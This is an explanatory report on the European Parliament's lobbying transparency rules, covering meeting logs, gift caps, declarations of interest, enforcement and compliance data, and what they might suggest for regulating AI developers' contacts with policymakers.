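# Publishing logs of lobbyist meetings and gift caps: what the European Parliament's disclosure rules suggest for AI developers' contacts with policymakers

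## What are meeting logs and gift caps, and why consider them for AI developers?

A meeting log is a published record of who met whom, when and about what. A gift cap is the maximum value of a gift that an official may accept. Both are used to regulate lobbying, the effort by companies, associations and campaign groups to influence public decisions. The European Parliament has had a gift cap since 2012 and has required some of its legislators to publish meetings since 2019. All of its roughly 720 elected Members (MEPs) must now publish their meetings with lobbyists, declare their outside interests and refuse all but small gifts. AI developers, meaning companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that build and release general-purpose AI models, lobby MEPs and many other policymakers. Anyone designing similar records for AI could therefore reasonably look first at the Parliament's experience.

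Suppose a lobbyist for an AI developer invites a Member of the European Parliament to dinner to discuss a draft law. The lobbyist argues for weakening one article, then pays for the meal, which costs EUR 80 per person. What could the public learn about this dinner?

The meeting should appear on Parliament's website because the lobbyist and the Member arranged it in advance. A chance conversation at a reception would not appear, since the duty covers only scheduled meetings. The EU's public list of lobbyists would show roughly what the company spends on lobbying in Brussels, and the Member's declaration of interests would show any paid work for the company. The free dinner, however, would probably not be disclosed. The Code of Conduct in the European Parliament's *Amendments to Parliament's Rules of Procedure* (2024) permits courtesy gifts worth less than about EUR 150, and its article on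 gifts does not require Members to declare them. The public would also not learn which words the lobbyist wanted to change.

### The EU institutions and their lobbyists

Three institutions make EU law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and oversees their application. It contains the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. The Parliament and the Council amend the Commission's proposals, and normally both must agree before a proposal becomes law. Voters elect the Parliament's Members directly, while the Council consists of ministers from the 27 national governments. Within Parliament, one Member, the rapporteur, drafts the position on each law, and the other political groups appoint shadow rapporteurs to follow the work. These few Members are the obvious targets for a lobbyist.

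The EU calls lobbyists "interest representatives", a term that covers hired consultants as well as any company, trade association, charity or think tank that tries to influence EU decisions. They sign up to the Transparency Register, where they state their budgets, clients and fields of interest. The Parliament and the Commission have run a joint register since 2011, with the Council as an observer from 2014, according to the European Parliament's *Third round of talks on the proposal for a mandatory Transparency Register*. The Council became a full partner under a 2021 agreement. By October 2026 the register listed more than 17,000 organisations, according to *By invitation only*, a study by Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026) for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU.

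The 2021 agreement made registration a precondition for certain lobbying activities, so the register is not fully "mandatory". The European Court of Auditors found that this condition covered only some activities and only top-ranking staff, and that the institutions had few means of enforcing it. Under the Code, Members of Parliament "should" meet only registered organisations, but they must publish a meeting whether or not the other side has registered. The Register describes organisations, and the logs complement it by recording which politician an organisation met and on what day.

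### Publishing, declaring and refusing

None of these rules aims to stop the meetings. Kergueno (2024) writes in *Briefing* that lobbying lets policymakers gather expertise from many sides before they decide, and the EU's auditors also call it part of the democratic process. Problems arise when only some sides get meetings, or when a politician has a private reason to listen to one of them. Publishing meetings and declaring interests address this by informing the public. A gift cap bans gifts above a set value, so it would work even if no citizen ever read a register.

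The main reason to publish meetings is to let outsiders detect unequal access. Kergueno and colleagues used the logs to do this for Omnibus I, a 2026 directive that cut companies' duties to report on sustainability and check their supply chains. They counted the published meetings of the responsible commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, of his private office, and of Parliament's rapporteur, Jörgen Warborn. Non-governmental organisations accounted for fewer than one in ten of these meetings, and small and medium-sized businesses for less than 4%, although relief for these businesses had been a main argument for the law. The Commission disputes the criticism, as Verstl (2026) reports in *Transparency kritisiert Einfluss von US-Lobbyisten auf EU-Politiker*. Even an undisputed count would not show whether absent organisations had asked for a meeting and been refused, because a log lists only those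 who got one.

Publication should also let rivals reply. If a campaign group sees in March that the rapporteur has discussed an article on liability with a large AI developer, it can ask for its own meeting before the committee votes in May. This only works if the entry appears in time. Kergueno and colleagues point out that officials can publish meetings retroactively. An entry that goes online in June may still help journalists and researchers, but it is too late for the campaign group to respond before the vote.

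Declarations of interests address a different worry, that the Member has something to gain. Members must list, among other things, board memberships, significant shareholdings, and paid outside work that brings in more than EUR 5,000 a year. The declarations are partly meant to deter conflicts of interest, since a Member who expects reporters to read them has a reason to turn down a consultancy contract from a firm with business before the committee. They also affect decisions inside Parliament, because a would-be rapporteur who declares a conflict of interest can take on the law only if a majority of the committee agrees. Members also declare their assets, but those statements remain private, as Soler explains in *From Brussels to Berlin*.

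The gift cap limits favours directly. The Code already bans Members from taking any benefit, whatever its value, in exchange for specific behaviour, but an exchange is hard to prove. A lobbyist can pay for dinner without asking for anything in return, and the Member may sincerely feel that nothing is owed. A cap rests on the assumption that people tend to repay kindnesses anyway, and investigators only have to check whether a gift was worth more than the limit, without having to prove intent. Where to set the limit is a matter of choice. Italy's Chamber of Deputies sets it at EUR 250, according to Soler, while the Italian Senate gives no figure and requires only that gifts follow "customs of courtesy".

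The cap also has an important exception. A third party that invites a Member to an event may pay for the Member's travel and hotel. The Parliament sets no limit on these payments but requires the Member to declare them. Because the AI industry holds many conferences, this exception may matter more than the limit on gifts such as dinners.

### How scandals produced the rules

In March 2011 the Sunday Times, a British newspaper, revealed that its reporters had posed as a lobbying agency and offered Members of the European Parliament money to change EU legislation. Three accepted offers of up to EUR 100,000 a year, according to Press Gazette's *Resignation and inquiry follows Sunday Times MEP cash for amendments scoop* (2011). Parliament's rules at the time gave it no way to sanction them, according to Freund's *Inside Job* (2016). Criminal courts could punish them, and EU Reporter noted four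 years later that two of the three had ended up in jail.

Parliament adopted its first Code of Conduct that December. *EP transparency reforms* (2011), a press release from Greens/EFA, one of the political groups behind the Code, lists the main points. Members had to declare their outside income in four bands, could no longer hold second jobs that involved lobbying on EU policy, and could not accept gifts worth more than EUR 150. The limit is still EUR 150, so inflation has lowered its real value. The Code did not require Members to publish their meetings.

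Parliament narrowly adopted that duty in January 2019, requiring rapporteurs, shadow rapporteurs and committee chairs to publish meetings with lobbyists on the laws they handled. The proposal needed 376 votes and got 380, with 224 against, in a secret ballot that the centre-right European People's Party had requested, according to the campaign group Democracy International. The Commission had frozen talks on the joint register in late 2018 to press Parliament into improving its own rules, and no scandal prompted the change. Publication remained a recommendation for all other Members.

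The Qatargate scandal broke on 9 December 2022, when Belgian police raided addresses in Brussels, seized large sums of cash and arrested several people. Among them were Eva Kaili, a Vice-President of the Parliament, and Antonio Panzeri, a former Member who ran a human rights organisation. Prosecutors suspect that Qatar and Morocco paid for favourable treatment in Parliament. Panzeri made a plea deal, and Kaili denies the charges. Qatar has denied wrongdoing and Morocco has complained of "judicial harassment", according to Noestlinger's *EU auditors say lobbyists can easily slip under bloc’s radar*. The case is still open. In September 2026 Belgian police questioned a former European commissioner, who denies having lobbied for Qatar, according to Euractiv's *Qatargate : la police belge interroge un ancien commissaire grec*.

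Parliament responded in September 2023 by rewriting the Code, voting 505 to 93 with 52 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Parliament strengthens rules on integrity, transparency and accountability* sets out the changes, which took effect that November. The duty to publish meetings now applied to every Member and extended to meetings with representatives of non-EU governments. Members also had to file statements of their assets, and the penalties for breaches increased. Oversight remained internal. The Parliament's President appoints the committee that advises on breaches, which grew from five sitting Members to eight.

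The 2023 reform is better justified as a way to make ordinary contacts visible, so that a hidden one looks odd once it is discovered, than as a way to record bribery. Nobody who takes a bribe enters it in a meeting log, and bribery was a crime long before the reform. Scandals have continued since then, including a corruption probe in 2025 linked to the Chinese technology company Huawei. The rules are also still expanding. On 2 December 2026 the Council announced its position on a draft law that would make those who lobby for non-EU governments register across the EU, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU sets path for lobbying transparency, targets non-EU influence campaigns* (2026). The Council will next negotiate the law with Parliament.

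### Why AI developers are a natural case

Only a handful of companies build the most capable general-purpose models. Among 17,000 organisations, a researcher looks for patterns, but with five or six developers, everyone already assumes that they meet the people who write the rules. A log of their meetings would be useful for showing how often they meet, which provisions they discuss, and who else got a hearing in the same weeks.

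These companies also know things that officials do not. A legislator who wants to know what a new model can do, or whether a proposed safety test is feasible, will often have to ask the firm that built it. Such a meeting is legitimate and probably necessary, but it is also an excellent opportunity to lobby. Yet the Commission's duty to publish meetings does not apply where officials themselves have requested facts, data or expertise. According to Kergueno and colleagues, the Commission used this loophole for a closed roundtable on Omnibus I with 110 organisations in February 2025, and Transparency International EU obtained the list of participants only 17 months later. In AI policy, where officials need technical advice all the time, such a broad exemption could keep most meetings out of the log.

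AI rules are still unfinished. Much of AI regulation depends on definitions and thresholds, such as how capable a model must be before extra duties apply, and a small change in wording can decide whether a product is covered. The rules are easiest to influence at this stage, which is also when a record of meetings would most help rivals and critics.

European experience with meeting logs applies more easily to AI developers' meetings with legislators than to their dealings with regulators. Members of the Parliament do not inspect companies, but a regulator such as the AI Office does, and much of its communication with developers will be supervisory, with the regulator checking or questioning the firm. A company that reports a security flaw in its model is not lobbying, and prompt publication might harm the public or make other companies less forthcoming.

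### Compliance, gaming and usefulness

Whether such rules work is really three separate questions, and a rule can do well on one and badly on another.

Compliance means that Members publish the meetings they have to publish, fully and on time, and turn down gifts above the cap. Researchers can count how many Members have published any meetings, but they can only estimate the share of meetings that went unpublished, because nobody has a complete list of the meetings that took place.

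Gaming a rule means obeying its letter while defeating its purpose. A lobbyist might, for example, visit without an appointment, send a trade association instead, or replace an expensive gift with an invitation to a conference abroad. None of this breaks a rule, so better enforcement would not stop it, and any remedy would have to come from redrafting the rules.

A meeting record is useful if it lets someone do something they otherwise couldn't, such as show that access is lopsided, get a meeting in response or expose a conflict of interest. A gift cap is useful if it reduces favours. A record can be complete and still not be useful. For example, on the Commission's official list of participants in the Omnibus I roundtable, one organisation appears only as a "grocery retail company". Deterrence is the hardest benefit to establish, because registers don't include the dinners that Members declined.

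## What must Members of the European Parliament publish about their meetings?

The main rule is in the Code of Conduct, which requires that Members "shall publish online all scheduled meetings relating to parliamentary business" with interest representatives or with the public authorities of non-EU countries. Whether a given meeting becomes public depends on how one reads a few of these terms. The wording dates from the September 2023 reform, whose full text is in the European Parliament's *Amendments to Parliament’s Rules of Procedure with a view to strengthening integrity* (2024). Parliament has since renumbered the Code, so the old Article 5a is now Article 7, but it last revised the content in 2023, according to the European Parliament's *About rules for Members*.

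### Who has to publish, and about whom

The duty applies to every Member and covers meetings that a parliamentary assistant attends on the Member's behalf. A Member may employ up to four accredited assistants in Brussels, Luxembourg or Strasbourg, and without this clause a lobbyist could meet one of them with no published record. The words "on his or her behalf" leave some room for argument, because an assistant who meets a lobbyist out of curiosity is perhaps not acting for the Member. The Members' rule does not cover advisers to the political groups, although they also help prepare amendments and voting positions.

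The Code takes its definition of an interest representative from the 2021 agreement on the Transparency Register, so Members do not have to log any activity that the agreement exempts.

Members must also publish meetings with non-EU governments and their embassies, but not with the governments of EU countries. A Member who discusses AI rules with the Indian embassy must publish the meeting, but need not publish a similar meeting with a minister from their own country, even though that minister may later vote on the same law in the Council.

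### "Scheduled" meetings on "parliamentary business"

The Code defines neither term. The closest thing to an official definition of "scheduled" is in the European Parliament's *Rules on conditionality and on the declaration and publication of meetings* (2025), which bind Parliament's managers but not its Members. Under those rules, a scheduled meeting is an in-person or remote meeting that the participants have arranged in advance. The definition excludes spontaneous or social encounters, public debates, and meetings on the programme of an official Parliament body.

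The Members' rule uses the same phrase, so it is reasonable to read it the same way. A video call and the pre-arranged dinner about a draft law would then count, but a panel discussion would not. A dinner with no stated topic is harder to classify, and a Member who preferred not to publish it could call it social.

"Parliamentary business" is similarly loose. Managers have to link each meeting to a report, opinion, resolution, plenary debate or urgency (a debate on a pressing human rights case, for example), but the Members' rule contains no such list. On a broad reading, the rule covers a Member who will vote on a law but has no part in drafting it. It is less clear whether the rule applies before a law has been proposed. A company that introduces itself to a newly elected Member a year before the Commission proposes anything could argue that the meeting involved no parliamentary business.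 Leaving such early meetings unpublished would be unfortunate, because they may shape how the Member later sees the subject.

The Code has two exemptions. Members must not publish a meeting if doing so would endanger someone's life, physical integrity or liberty, as it might for a dissident from an authoritarian country. They may also withhold a meeting for "other compelling reasons", which the Code does not list. In both cases the Member must instead declare the meeting to Parliament's President, who can keep it confidential or publish it later or without names, so Parliament should still have a record of it. The second exemption still looks risky, because Members make the first judgement about what is compelling and the public cannot see how often they use it.

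### Members may still meet unregistered lobbyists

Under the Code, Members "should", rather than "shall", meet only lobbyists who have signed the Transparency Register. In legal drafting of this kind, "should" makes a recommendation rather than an obligation, so Members may still meet lobbyists who have not signed.

The EU Transparency Register lists the conditions that each institution places on contacts with lobbyists and puts an asterisk beside those that make registration a precondition. The Commission's rules on meetings have an asterisk but the Members' rule does not, which also suggests that lobbyists need not register before meeting Members. Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2025), in *MEPs and their lobby meetings, one year in*, an analysis for Transparency International EU, complains that unregistered organisations are "still allowed to engage with MEPs". Two American groups in the logs, the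 Heritage Foundation and Republicans for National Renewal, were not on the register.

During the 2019 reform, supporters of a mandatory version of the publication rule had to drop it. Transparency International EU's *Hanging by a thread* reports that Parliament's legal service had advised that such a rule would be incompatible with Members' "free mandate", the principle that nobody may give an elected Member orders. This principle appears in Rule 2 of Parliament's Rules of Procedure, which protects Members from "any instructions" in the July 2025 version (European Parliament, 2025).

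The argument has some force, since a small local group should perhaps not have to fill in a form in Brussels before talking to its representative. But it is hard to reconcile with Parliament's other rules. The Code already limits whom Members may deal with, because it forbids them to engage with a former Member as a lobbyist, in any activity that could influence policy, for six months after that person leaves office. Parliament also bars unregistered lobbyists from co-hosting events on its premises and from taking part in the activities there of intergroups, the cross-party clubs that Members form around a subject. An unregistered company can therefore meet the rapporteur alone but cannot co-host a panel discussion in the building.

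### What an entry contains, and when it is due

Members publish through a form on Parliament's website, and the Code itself does not list the fields. The website MP of the Week's *Daniel Freund*, an unofficial copy of one Member's log, gives an idea of the result. It has columns for the date, the Member's capacity (such as rapporteur), the subject, the legislative procedure, the organisation and its register entry, but none for what anyone argued or asked for. In one row, Freund met the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, among others, on 2 June 2026, as an ordinary Member, about the "Hungarian Election Outcome". The procedure field in that row is blank.

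The article on meetings also sets no deadline. The Code leaves details to implementing measures by the Bureau, the body of senior Members that runs Parliament's internal affairs. Parliament's guidance on the 2019 rule, reproduced in Transparency International EU's *Explanatory on Methodology and Disclaimer* (2024), set fairly demanding deadlines. Rapporteurs, shadow rapporteurs and chairs had to publish their meetings before the committee vote, or before the plenary vote if the meeting took place after the committee stage. If a meeting was too close to the vote for that, they had until the end of the following week.

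This deadline was sensible because it aimed to put the entry online while a rival could still respond. But it is hard to apply to the present duty. Parliament wrote the guidance for Members in charge of a particular report, whereas a Member who discusses half a dozen subjects with a trade association has no single vote to count back from. Even under the old rule, Transparency International EU found compliance hard to track because the dates of votes and meetings were in different parts of Parliament's websites. The managers' rule sets a limit of 30 calendar days, which anyone can check, but an entry that meets it can easily appear after a vote.

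### The rapporteur's list of outside input

Lobbyists who cannot get a meeting can still email a position paper or a ready-made amendment. The 2023 reform therefore introduced a separate duty for rapporteurs, now Article 8 of the Code. They must list the organisations and people who gave them input on the subject in an annex to the report or opinion. Before the reform, this was voluntary. The confidentiality exemptions for meetings also apply to this list.

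This list, which the EU calls a "legislative footprint", includes contacts that a meeting log would miss. But only rapporteurs have to produce one. Shadow rapporteurs, who negotiate compromises for their groups, do not, and neither do other committee members who table amendments. The list also only has to name the contacts, so a company whose wording the rapporteur copied into the report would appear in the same way as a consumer group whose letter the rapporteur ignored. And because the list accompanies the report, it is more useful for reconstructing how a text came about than for influencing the draft.

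### New rules for visitors and staff in 2025

In May 2025 Parliament introduced rules for its buildings and its own staff. Fortuna reports for Euronews, in *‘Non-staffers go home’*, that lobbyists with an access badge must now activate it on each visit and declare whether they have come for a meeting or an official event. The new access rules (European Parliament, 2025) also require the Secretary-General, who heads the administration, to develop a log recording the date, time and purpose of each adult visitor's entry. Accredited journalists and the staff of other EU institutions are exempt. Since September 2025 lobbyists have also needed an invitation to enter the outlying buildings in Brussels, or to walk around the area in Strasbourg where Members have their offices.

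An entry log could help show which meetings are missing from Members' own logs, because it relies on visitors' declarations rather than Members'. If a company's lobbyist came to Parliament for meetings on five days in March and no Member published a meeting with that company, there would be reason to ask whether a meeting might have gone unpublished. But the access rules do not provide for publishing the entry log or require it to name the Member visited, so only Parliament's own services could make the comparison, and only roughly. The log would also miss meetings held elsewhere, and one industry representative told Fortuna that the restrictions would "bring business to the bars".

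Since 1 September 2025, managers in Parliament's permanent administration, from the Secretary-General down to team leaders, must declare their scheduled meetings on parliamentary business with lobbyists and non-EU officials. Each entry gives the manager's name and function, the organisation, the date and place, and the report, resolution or debate concerned, but not the name of the individual lobbyist. Managers may meet only registered interest representatives, unless the Secretary-General grants an exception. These unelected managers are therefore subject to a stricter rule than rapporteurs are.

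Political groups can choose to apply the managers' rule to their own staff. The Good Lobby (2025), a campaign organisation, expected the groups' choices to differ. Parliament must evaluate the rule by September 2027.

### The Commission's stricter rule

The Commission has published the meetings of commissioners and directors-general, its most senior officials, under decisions from November 2014. In December 2024 it extended the duty to about 1,500 officials, by The Good Lobby's count. They must also publish minutes with the main arguments and conclusions. Unlike Members, Commission officials may meet only lobbyists who have already registered.

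If the lobbyist's guest at the dinner had been a Commission official covered by the rule, the published minutes should include the argument for weakening the article. A rival could then answer that argument instead of guessing at it from the company's name and a two-word subject line. But the official who writes the minutes decides what was a main argument, and a lobbyist who knows they will go online may save the frankest point for a phone call. The Commission's exemption for information that officials have requested also remains, and meetings that fall under it produce no public minutes.

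The institutions differ partly because the Commission employs its officials and can instruct them to take minutes. Members of Parliament have no employer in that sense, and they must themselves vote for any duty that would bind them.

### Who enforces the rules

Suppose a journalist discovers that a Member met a lobbyist by appointment and never published the meeting. The journalist can tell Parliament's President or, since the 2023 reform, go straight to the Advisory Committee on the Conduct of Members, which consists of eight sitting Members. If the President thinks that the log is substantially wrong or out of date, the procedure runs as follows:

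- The President asks the Member for clarification.
- If the answer is unsatisfactory, the President consults the Advisory Committee, which may recommend a correction.
- If the President then finds a breach, the Member has 15 calendar days to correct the record.
- If the Member does not comply, the President imposes a penalty, against which the Member can appeal internally.

A Member who forgets to publish a meeting, or claims to have forgotten, can thus correct the record without punishment. This is fair for honest mistakes, but it also means that hiding a single meeting carries little risk. But if failures to disclose are "systematic, severe or repetitive", the President must refer them to the committee, which can recommend a penalty at once. The committee must also monitor compliance on its own initiative, but it can only advise the President, who makes the decision.

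The lightest penalty is a reprimand. The President can also bar a Member from representing Parliament in delegations for up to a year. Other penalties are withholding the Member's daily allowance or suspending the Member from parliamentary activities, either of which can last 2 to 60 days. The maximum was 30 days before the reform. A suspended Member can still vote in plenary. For repeated breaches, the President may double these penalties and can also propose removing the Member from posts such as committee chair. Penalties stay on Parliament's website for at least two years, or three if they involve the allowance or a suspension, although the President can shorten this for minor breaches.

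The allowance is EUR 359 a day in 2026, so losing it for 60 days would cost a Member up to EUR 21,540, or nearly two months' salary before tax. Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2026), in *Enforcement set up by MEPs, for MEPs*, considers the available penalties too weak to deter anyone and prefers fines proportionate to the misconduct. The maximum penalty is not very different from a fine, though. The more serious problem is that Parliament does not seem to use these penalties at all in cases involving meetings.

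No Member is known to have been penalised for failing to publish a meeting. The nearest case dates from March 2025, when President Roberta Metsola temporarily withdrew the daily allowance of Alvise Pérez, a Spanish Member. Agence Europe's *Poland’s Grzegorz Braun and Spain’s Alvise Pérez penalised* (2025) says he breached his duty to be transparent about his activities, but does not mention meetings. Penalties for bad behaviour in the chamber are easier to find. Metsola withdrew 30 days' allowance from Grzegorz Braun, a Polish Member, for disrupting a tribute to the victims of Nazism. In October 2024 she had withdrawn seven days' allowance from the Romanian Member Diana Iovanovici Şoşoacă for disrupting a debate, as recorded in the European Parliament's *Sanktionen* (2024). An unpublished meeting is harder to detect than a disruption that hundreds of people witness in plenary.

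Despite the lack of penalties, the President may have privately persuaded some Members to fill gaps. Parliament must publish penalties, but the Code does not require it to publish requests for clarification or correction, so outsiders cannot tell whether this has happened. Engelbrecht-Bogdanov saw "no discernible consequences" for Members who published nothing.

Complaints do not seem to achieve much either. In February 2025 Transparency International EU complained to the Advisory Committee about a possible conflict of interest involving Stefan Köhler, a Member who worked on farming laws while heading a regional farmers' association. A year later it had received no answer to that complaint, or to one it made in December 2025 about Warborn, the rapporteur for Omnibus I. Both complaints concern outside interests, but the same committee would handle a complaint about meetings. The European Ombudsman,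 who investigates complaints about the EU institutions, has criticised Parliament for not telling the public how to report a breach, and wants Parliament to keep complainants informed.

In *Discharge 2024* (2026), the European Parliament's yearly verdict on its own budget, Members welcomed the Advisory Committee's monitoring but noted "recurring issues relating to completeness and clarity" in the published meetings and declarations. They asked the administration to follow up consistently when entries look wrong.

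### The joint ethics body

In May 2024 the Parliament, the Commission, the Council and five other EU institutions and bodies agreed to create a joint body for ethical standards, but this outside check so far exists only as an agreement. Its board would consist of one senior representative from each of them and five independent experts, according to Euronews' *European Parliament blocks new EU transparency rules* (2025). The board would have a modest remit. It would write common minimum standards of conduct and general procedures for monitoring compliance, while Parliament's President would still decide individual penalties. In July 2023 Parliament called the Commission's original proposal "unsatisfactory" because the body would not be truly independent, according to Eunews (2025).

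Each institution then had to adopt internal rules to make the agreement work. Parliament's first attempt failed in May 2025. The rejected text covered practical matters such as how to appoint the experts and Parliament's representative on the board. In the April 2026 budget resolution, Members acknowledged that Parliament is still bound by the agreement and must comply with it "without any further delay".

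## How many Members publish their meetings, and who does not?

By February 2026, about nine in ten Members of the European Parliament had published at least one meeting in the current term. Only about half had done so at a similar point in the previous term, before the 2023 reform. The reform probably explains most of this change. The share of their meetings that Members publish is much harder to estimate, because a single entry counts a Member as publishing and nobody knows how many meetings took place.

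### Before the reform

From July 2019 until November 2023, only rapporteurs, shadow rapporteurs and committee chairs had to publish their meetings with lobbyists, and only those about their own reports. *MEPs have published over 8,000 lobby meetings* (Kergueno, 2020) found that 259 of 704 Members (37%) had published at least one meeting by the end of the first year. *Half of all MEPs do not disclose any meeting with lobbies*, by the Spanish newsroom Civio, used data from Members' official profiles and found that 359 of 705 had done so by April 2021.

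Progress then stalled. *The Elephant in the Room* (Teixeira, Hinds and Pearson, 2022) analysed 28,344 meetings that Members published between July 2019 and June 2022. The annual total fell from 9,700 in the first year to 9,300 in the last, and still only just over half of Members had used the system (Pearson, 2022, *Transparency International EU finds patchy publication of lobby meetings among MEPs*).

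Some Members whose roles required them to publish their meetings had not done so either. In June 2020 Kergueno found entries linked to reports for only 16 of the 22 committee chairs. It is hard to believe that the other six had gone a year without meeting a lobbyist about any report before their committees, but outsiders could not check, because no central list showed which Members had to publish. A few months later Transparency International EU found only two chairs who had published nothing at all.

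At least some Members with empty logs had met lobbyists. After the Irish Times contacted five such Members for *Five Irish MEPs did not disclose any lobbying meetings over three years* (2022), Deirdre Clune added 28 meetings, 21 of which she had held as shadow rapporteur on the AI Act, and blamed an "administrative oversight". Luke Ming Flanagan added seven. Colm Markey, whose social media posts showed him with farmers' unions, said these were "general meetings" that he saw no reason to register. The rules of the time probably allowed him to leave them out. Clune may not have missed the formal deadline either, since the lead committees voted on the AI Act only in May 2023. But in November 2022, while Members were still negotiating the text, her log showed none of those 21 meetings.

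### After the reform

The current term began in July 2024 with the new duty already in force for every Member. Transparency International EU's *MEPs and their lobby meetings, one year in* counted over 30,000 published meetings in the first year, 314% more than in a similar period of the previous term. Compared with the 8,310 meetings that Kergueno had counted by 19 June 2020, the increase is closer to 260%. Published meetings more than tripled on either baseline, though the pandemic disrupted lobbying for part of that earlier year and probably lowered the count.

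The total has kept growing at a similar pace. *Who really has the EU's ear* (Kergueno, 2026) reports 63,518 published meetings as of 27 April 2026, compared with 64,151 for the whole of the previous five-year term. *Methodology & caveats* (MP of the Week, 2026) reports 65,238 as of 8 June, so Members have now published more meetings in two years than were published in the whole previous term.

Part of this increase comes from the rule's wider scope, which now includes assistants' meetings. EU Matrix's *MEP Stakeholder Outreach Index* (2026) reports that almost 28% of entries are labelled as meetings taken by staff. If the share was the same in the first year, about 8,000 of the 30,000 entries recorded meetings that the old rule did not cover for any Member. The other 22,000 or so would still be more than two and a half times Kergueno's figure for 2020, though some of them were meetings with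 non-EU governments, which the reform also added.

The number of Members who publish no meetings has fallen sharply. Transparency International EU counted 88 in June 2025, about 12% of the Parliament. Soler and Dell'Anna (2025) count 90 in *Defence sector intensifies lobbying efforts in the EU Parliament, new data shows*. Most of them sit with the far-right Europe of Sovereign Nations group (ESN) or the hard-right European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), or belong to no group (non-attached).

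More recently, EU Matrix, a political forecasting institute, counted 662 Members with at least one declared meeting between June 2024 and February 2026. With 720 seats, that leaves about 58 Members, or 8%, with none. The true number could be slightly higher, because some Members left during the term and the 662 may include both them and their replacements. The fall from 88 to 58 is also less meaningful than it looks, because publishing one meeting permanently removes a Member from the list of non-publishers. A fairer comparison is with April 2021, at about the same point in the previous term, when Civio found that 346 Members had published none.

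### Differences between groups and countries

The EU Matrix index ranks Members by "outreach" rather than transparency. It splits each meeting into pairs of one Member and one organisation, so a meeting between three Members and two companies produces six entries. EU Matrix gives each entry points based on the size of the organisation's lobbying staff, capped at 50 people, and divides the points among the Members present. It reduces the score by a fifth if an assistant took the meeting. A Member who met a company with 50 lobbyists would earn about four times as many points as one who met a charity with a single lobbyist. The scores are not much use for judging compliance, but the counts behind them are the most detailed available for the current term.

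The counts are higher than in other sources because of the pairs. The index lists 391 meetings for Daniel Freund, a German Green, while MP of the Week lists 238, even though its period ends three months later.

The Greens/EFA have the highest average of any political group, with 158 entries per publishing Member. The liberal Renew group follows with 149, then the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D) with 109 and the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) with 104. The Left averages 68 and the ECR 56. Two far-right groups have the lowest averages, Patriots for Europe with 29 and ESN with 14. Patriots for Europe is the third-largest group in Parliament, but Transparency International EU found that its Members accounted for only 4% of published meetings in the first year.

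Differences between countries are at least as wide. The table shows Teixeira and colleagues' figures for 2019–22 and EU Matrix's for 2024–26, alongside each country's number of seats.

| Country | Share of Members with at least one entry, July 2019 to June 2022 | Members with at least one entry, June 2024 to February 2026 | Average entries per publishing Member, June 2024 to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
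| Finland | 93% | 15 of 15 | 290 |
| Denmark | 93% | 15 of 15 | 172 |
| Germany | 76% | 87 of 96 | 153 |
| Sweden | 95% | 21 of 21 | 133 |
| France | 62% | 79 of 81 | 92 |
| Italy | 42% | 72 of 76 | 54 |
| Cyprus | 17% | 4 of 6 | 35 |
| Poland | 31% | 40 of 53 | 33 |
| Latvia | 25% | 9 of 9 | 31 |
| Greece | 10% | 14 of 21 | 27 |

Countries now differ much less in the share of their Members who have published any meetings. All nine Latvian Members now publish meetings, up from only a quarter before. About half of the Members who still publish none are from Poland, Germany and Greece.

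The averages show that a Member needs very few entries to count as publishing under the simplest measure. One of Cyprus's four publishing Members made 133 entries in 21 months, while the other three made six between them. Transparency International EU's *Parliament meetings*, the live database behind its counts, uses the same low threshold in its graphs by group and country.

### Which Members published under the old rule

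*Legislative Transparency in the European Parliament* (Font and Pérez-Durán, 2022), the most careful study of who publishes, predates the reform. It covers the first two years of the previous term, from July 2019 to June 2021, and includes 656 of the 705 Members then in office. It excludes the other 49 because they had no party or their party lacked the ideological scores needed for the analysis. Of the 656 Members included, 53% had published at least one meeting.

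Font and Pérez-Durán assumed that the other 47%, who had no entries, had usually held meetings without publishing them. They based this on a 2015 survey in which fewer than 1% of the Members who responded reported no contact with any type of interest group. The Irish cases support this assumption.

They then used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a "yes". The odds are the probability of publishing divided by the probability of not publishing. The regression was "multilevel", meaning that it allowed for the fact that Members from the same national party or country tend to behave alike and so are not fully independent cases. It also adjusted for differences between Parliament's political groups. Three factors had clear effects:

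- Holding a role with a duty to publish (rapporteur, shadow rapporteur or committee chair) multiplied the odds by about 3. For an otherwise typical Member, the probability of publishing rose from 0.43 to 0.69.
- Each step along a ten-point scale of party values multiplied the odds by 0.8. The scale runs from green and libertarian parties to traditionalist and nationalist ones, and the probability fell from 0.84 at one end to 0.35 at the other.
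- Each extra point on a World Bank index of how well a Member's home country controls corruption multiplied the odds by 1.07. Small steps add up, because EU countries range from 50 to 99 on this index, and the probability rose from 0.21 for the lowest-scoring country to 0.87 for the highest.

In the first result, a probability of 0.43 means odds of 0.43 to 0.57, or about 0.75. Multiplying those odds by 3.01, the exact estimate, gives about 2.27, or a probability of 0.69.

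Whether a party was populist made no detectable difference once the model included the other factors. Women's odds of publishing meetings were about 1.8 times men's. The gap was smaller with a conventional left–right scale instead of the scale of values, running from 0.85 on the far left to 0.52 on the far right. The main results held when Font and Pérez-Durán replaced the yes-or-no outcome with the number of meetings published, although younger Members then also published more.

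The effect of a mandatory role matters most to anyone designing a new rule, but it is also the hardest to interpret. Nearly every Member meets some lobbyists, so a lack of meetings cannot explain the whole gap. But lobbyists seek out Members who hold such roles, and a Member with a hundred meetings has many more chances to publish one than a Member with five. Groups may also give important reports to their more diligent Members, who might have published anyway. The estimate of 0.43 to 0.69 therefore probably overstates the effect of the duty itself.

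Another problem is that the outcome is only yes or no. A shadow rapporteur who held forty meetings on a law and published one of them counts as a "yes", as does one who published only an unrelated meeting. This was quite possible, since 78% of the entries Kergueno analysed in 2020 were voluntary. Font and Pérez-Durán acknowledge that their study covers who reports, not how complete the reports are. They also note that Members may leave out the meetings that would embarrass them most.

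Even with these limits, the figure of 0.69 is not encouraging, because it implies that about three in ten otherwise typical Members with a binding role had published nothing in two years. The duty to publish seems to have helped, but many of the Members it covered apparently ignored it or did not realise it applied to them.

### Legal duty, party norms and missing penalties

The best evidence that the 2023 duty changed behaviour comes from the EPP. It is the largest group and holds many posts that matter to lobbyists, so its Members are unlikely to have lacked invitations. Yet under the old rule they published an average of 27 meetings each over three years, compared with 50 for S&D and 33 for The Left. In the current term they publish almost as many as S&D. The two sets of figures use different counting methods, but this should have little effect on how the EPP compares with S&D. A longstanding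 party norm cannot explain why the EPP caught up once publication became compulsory for everyone.

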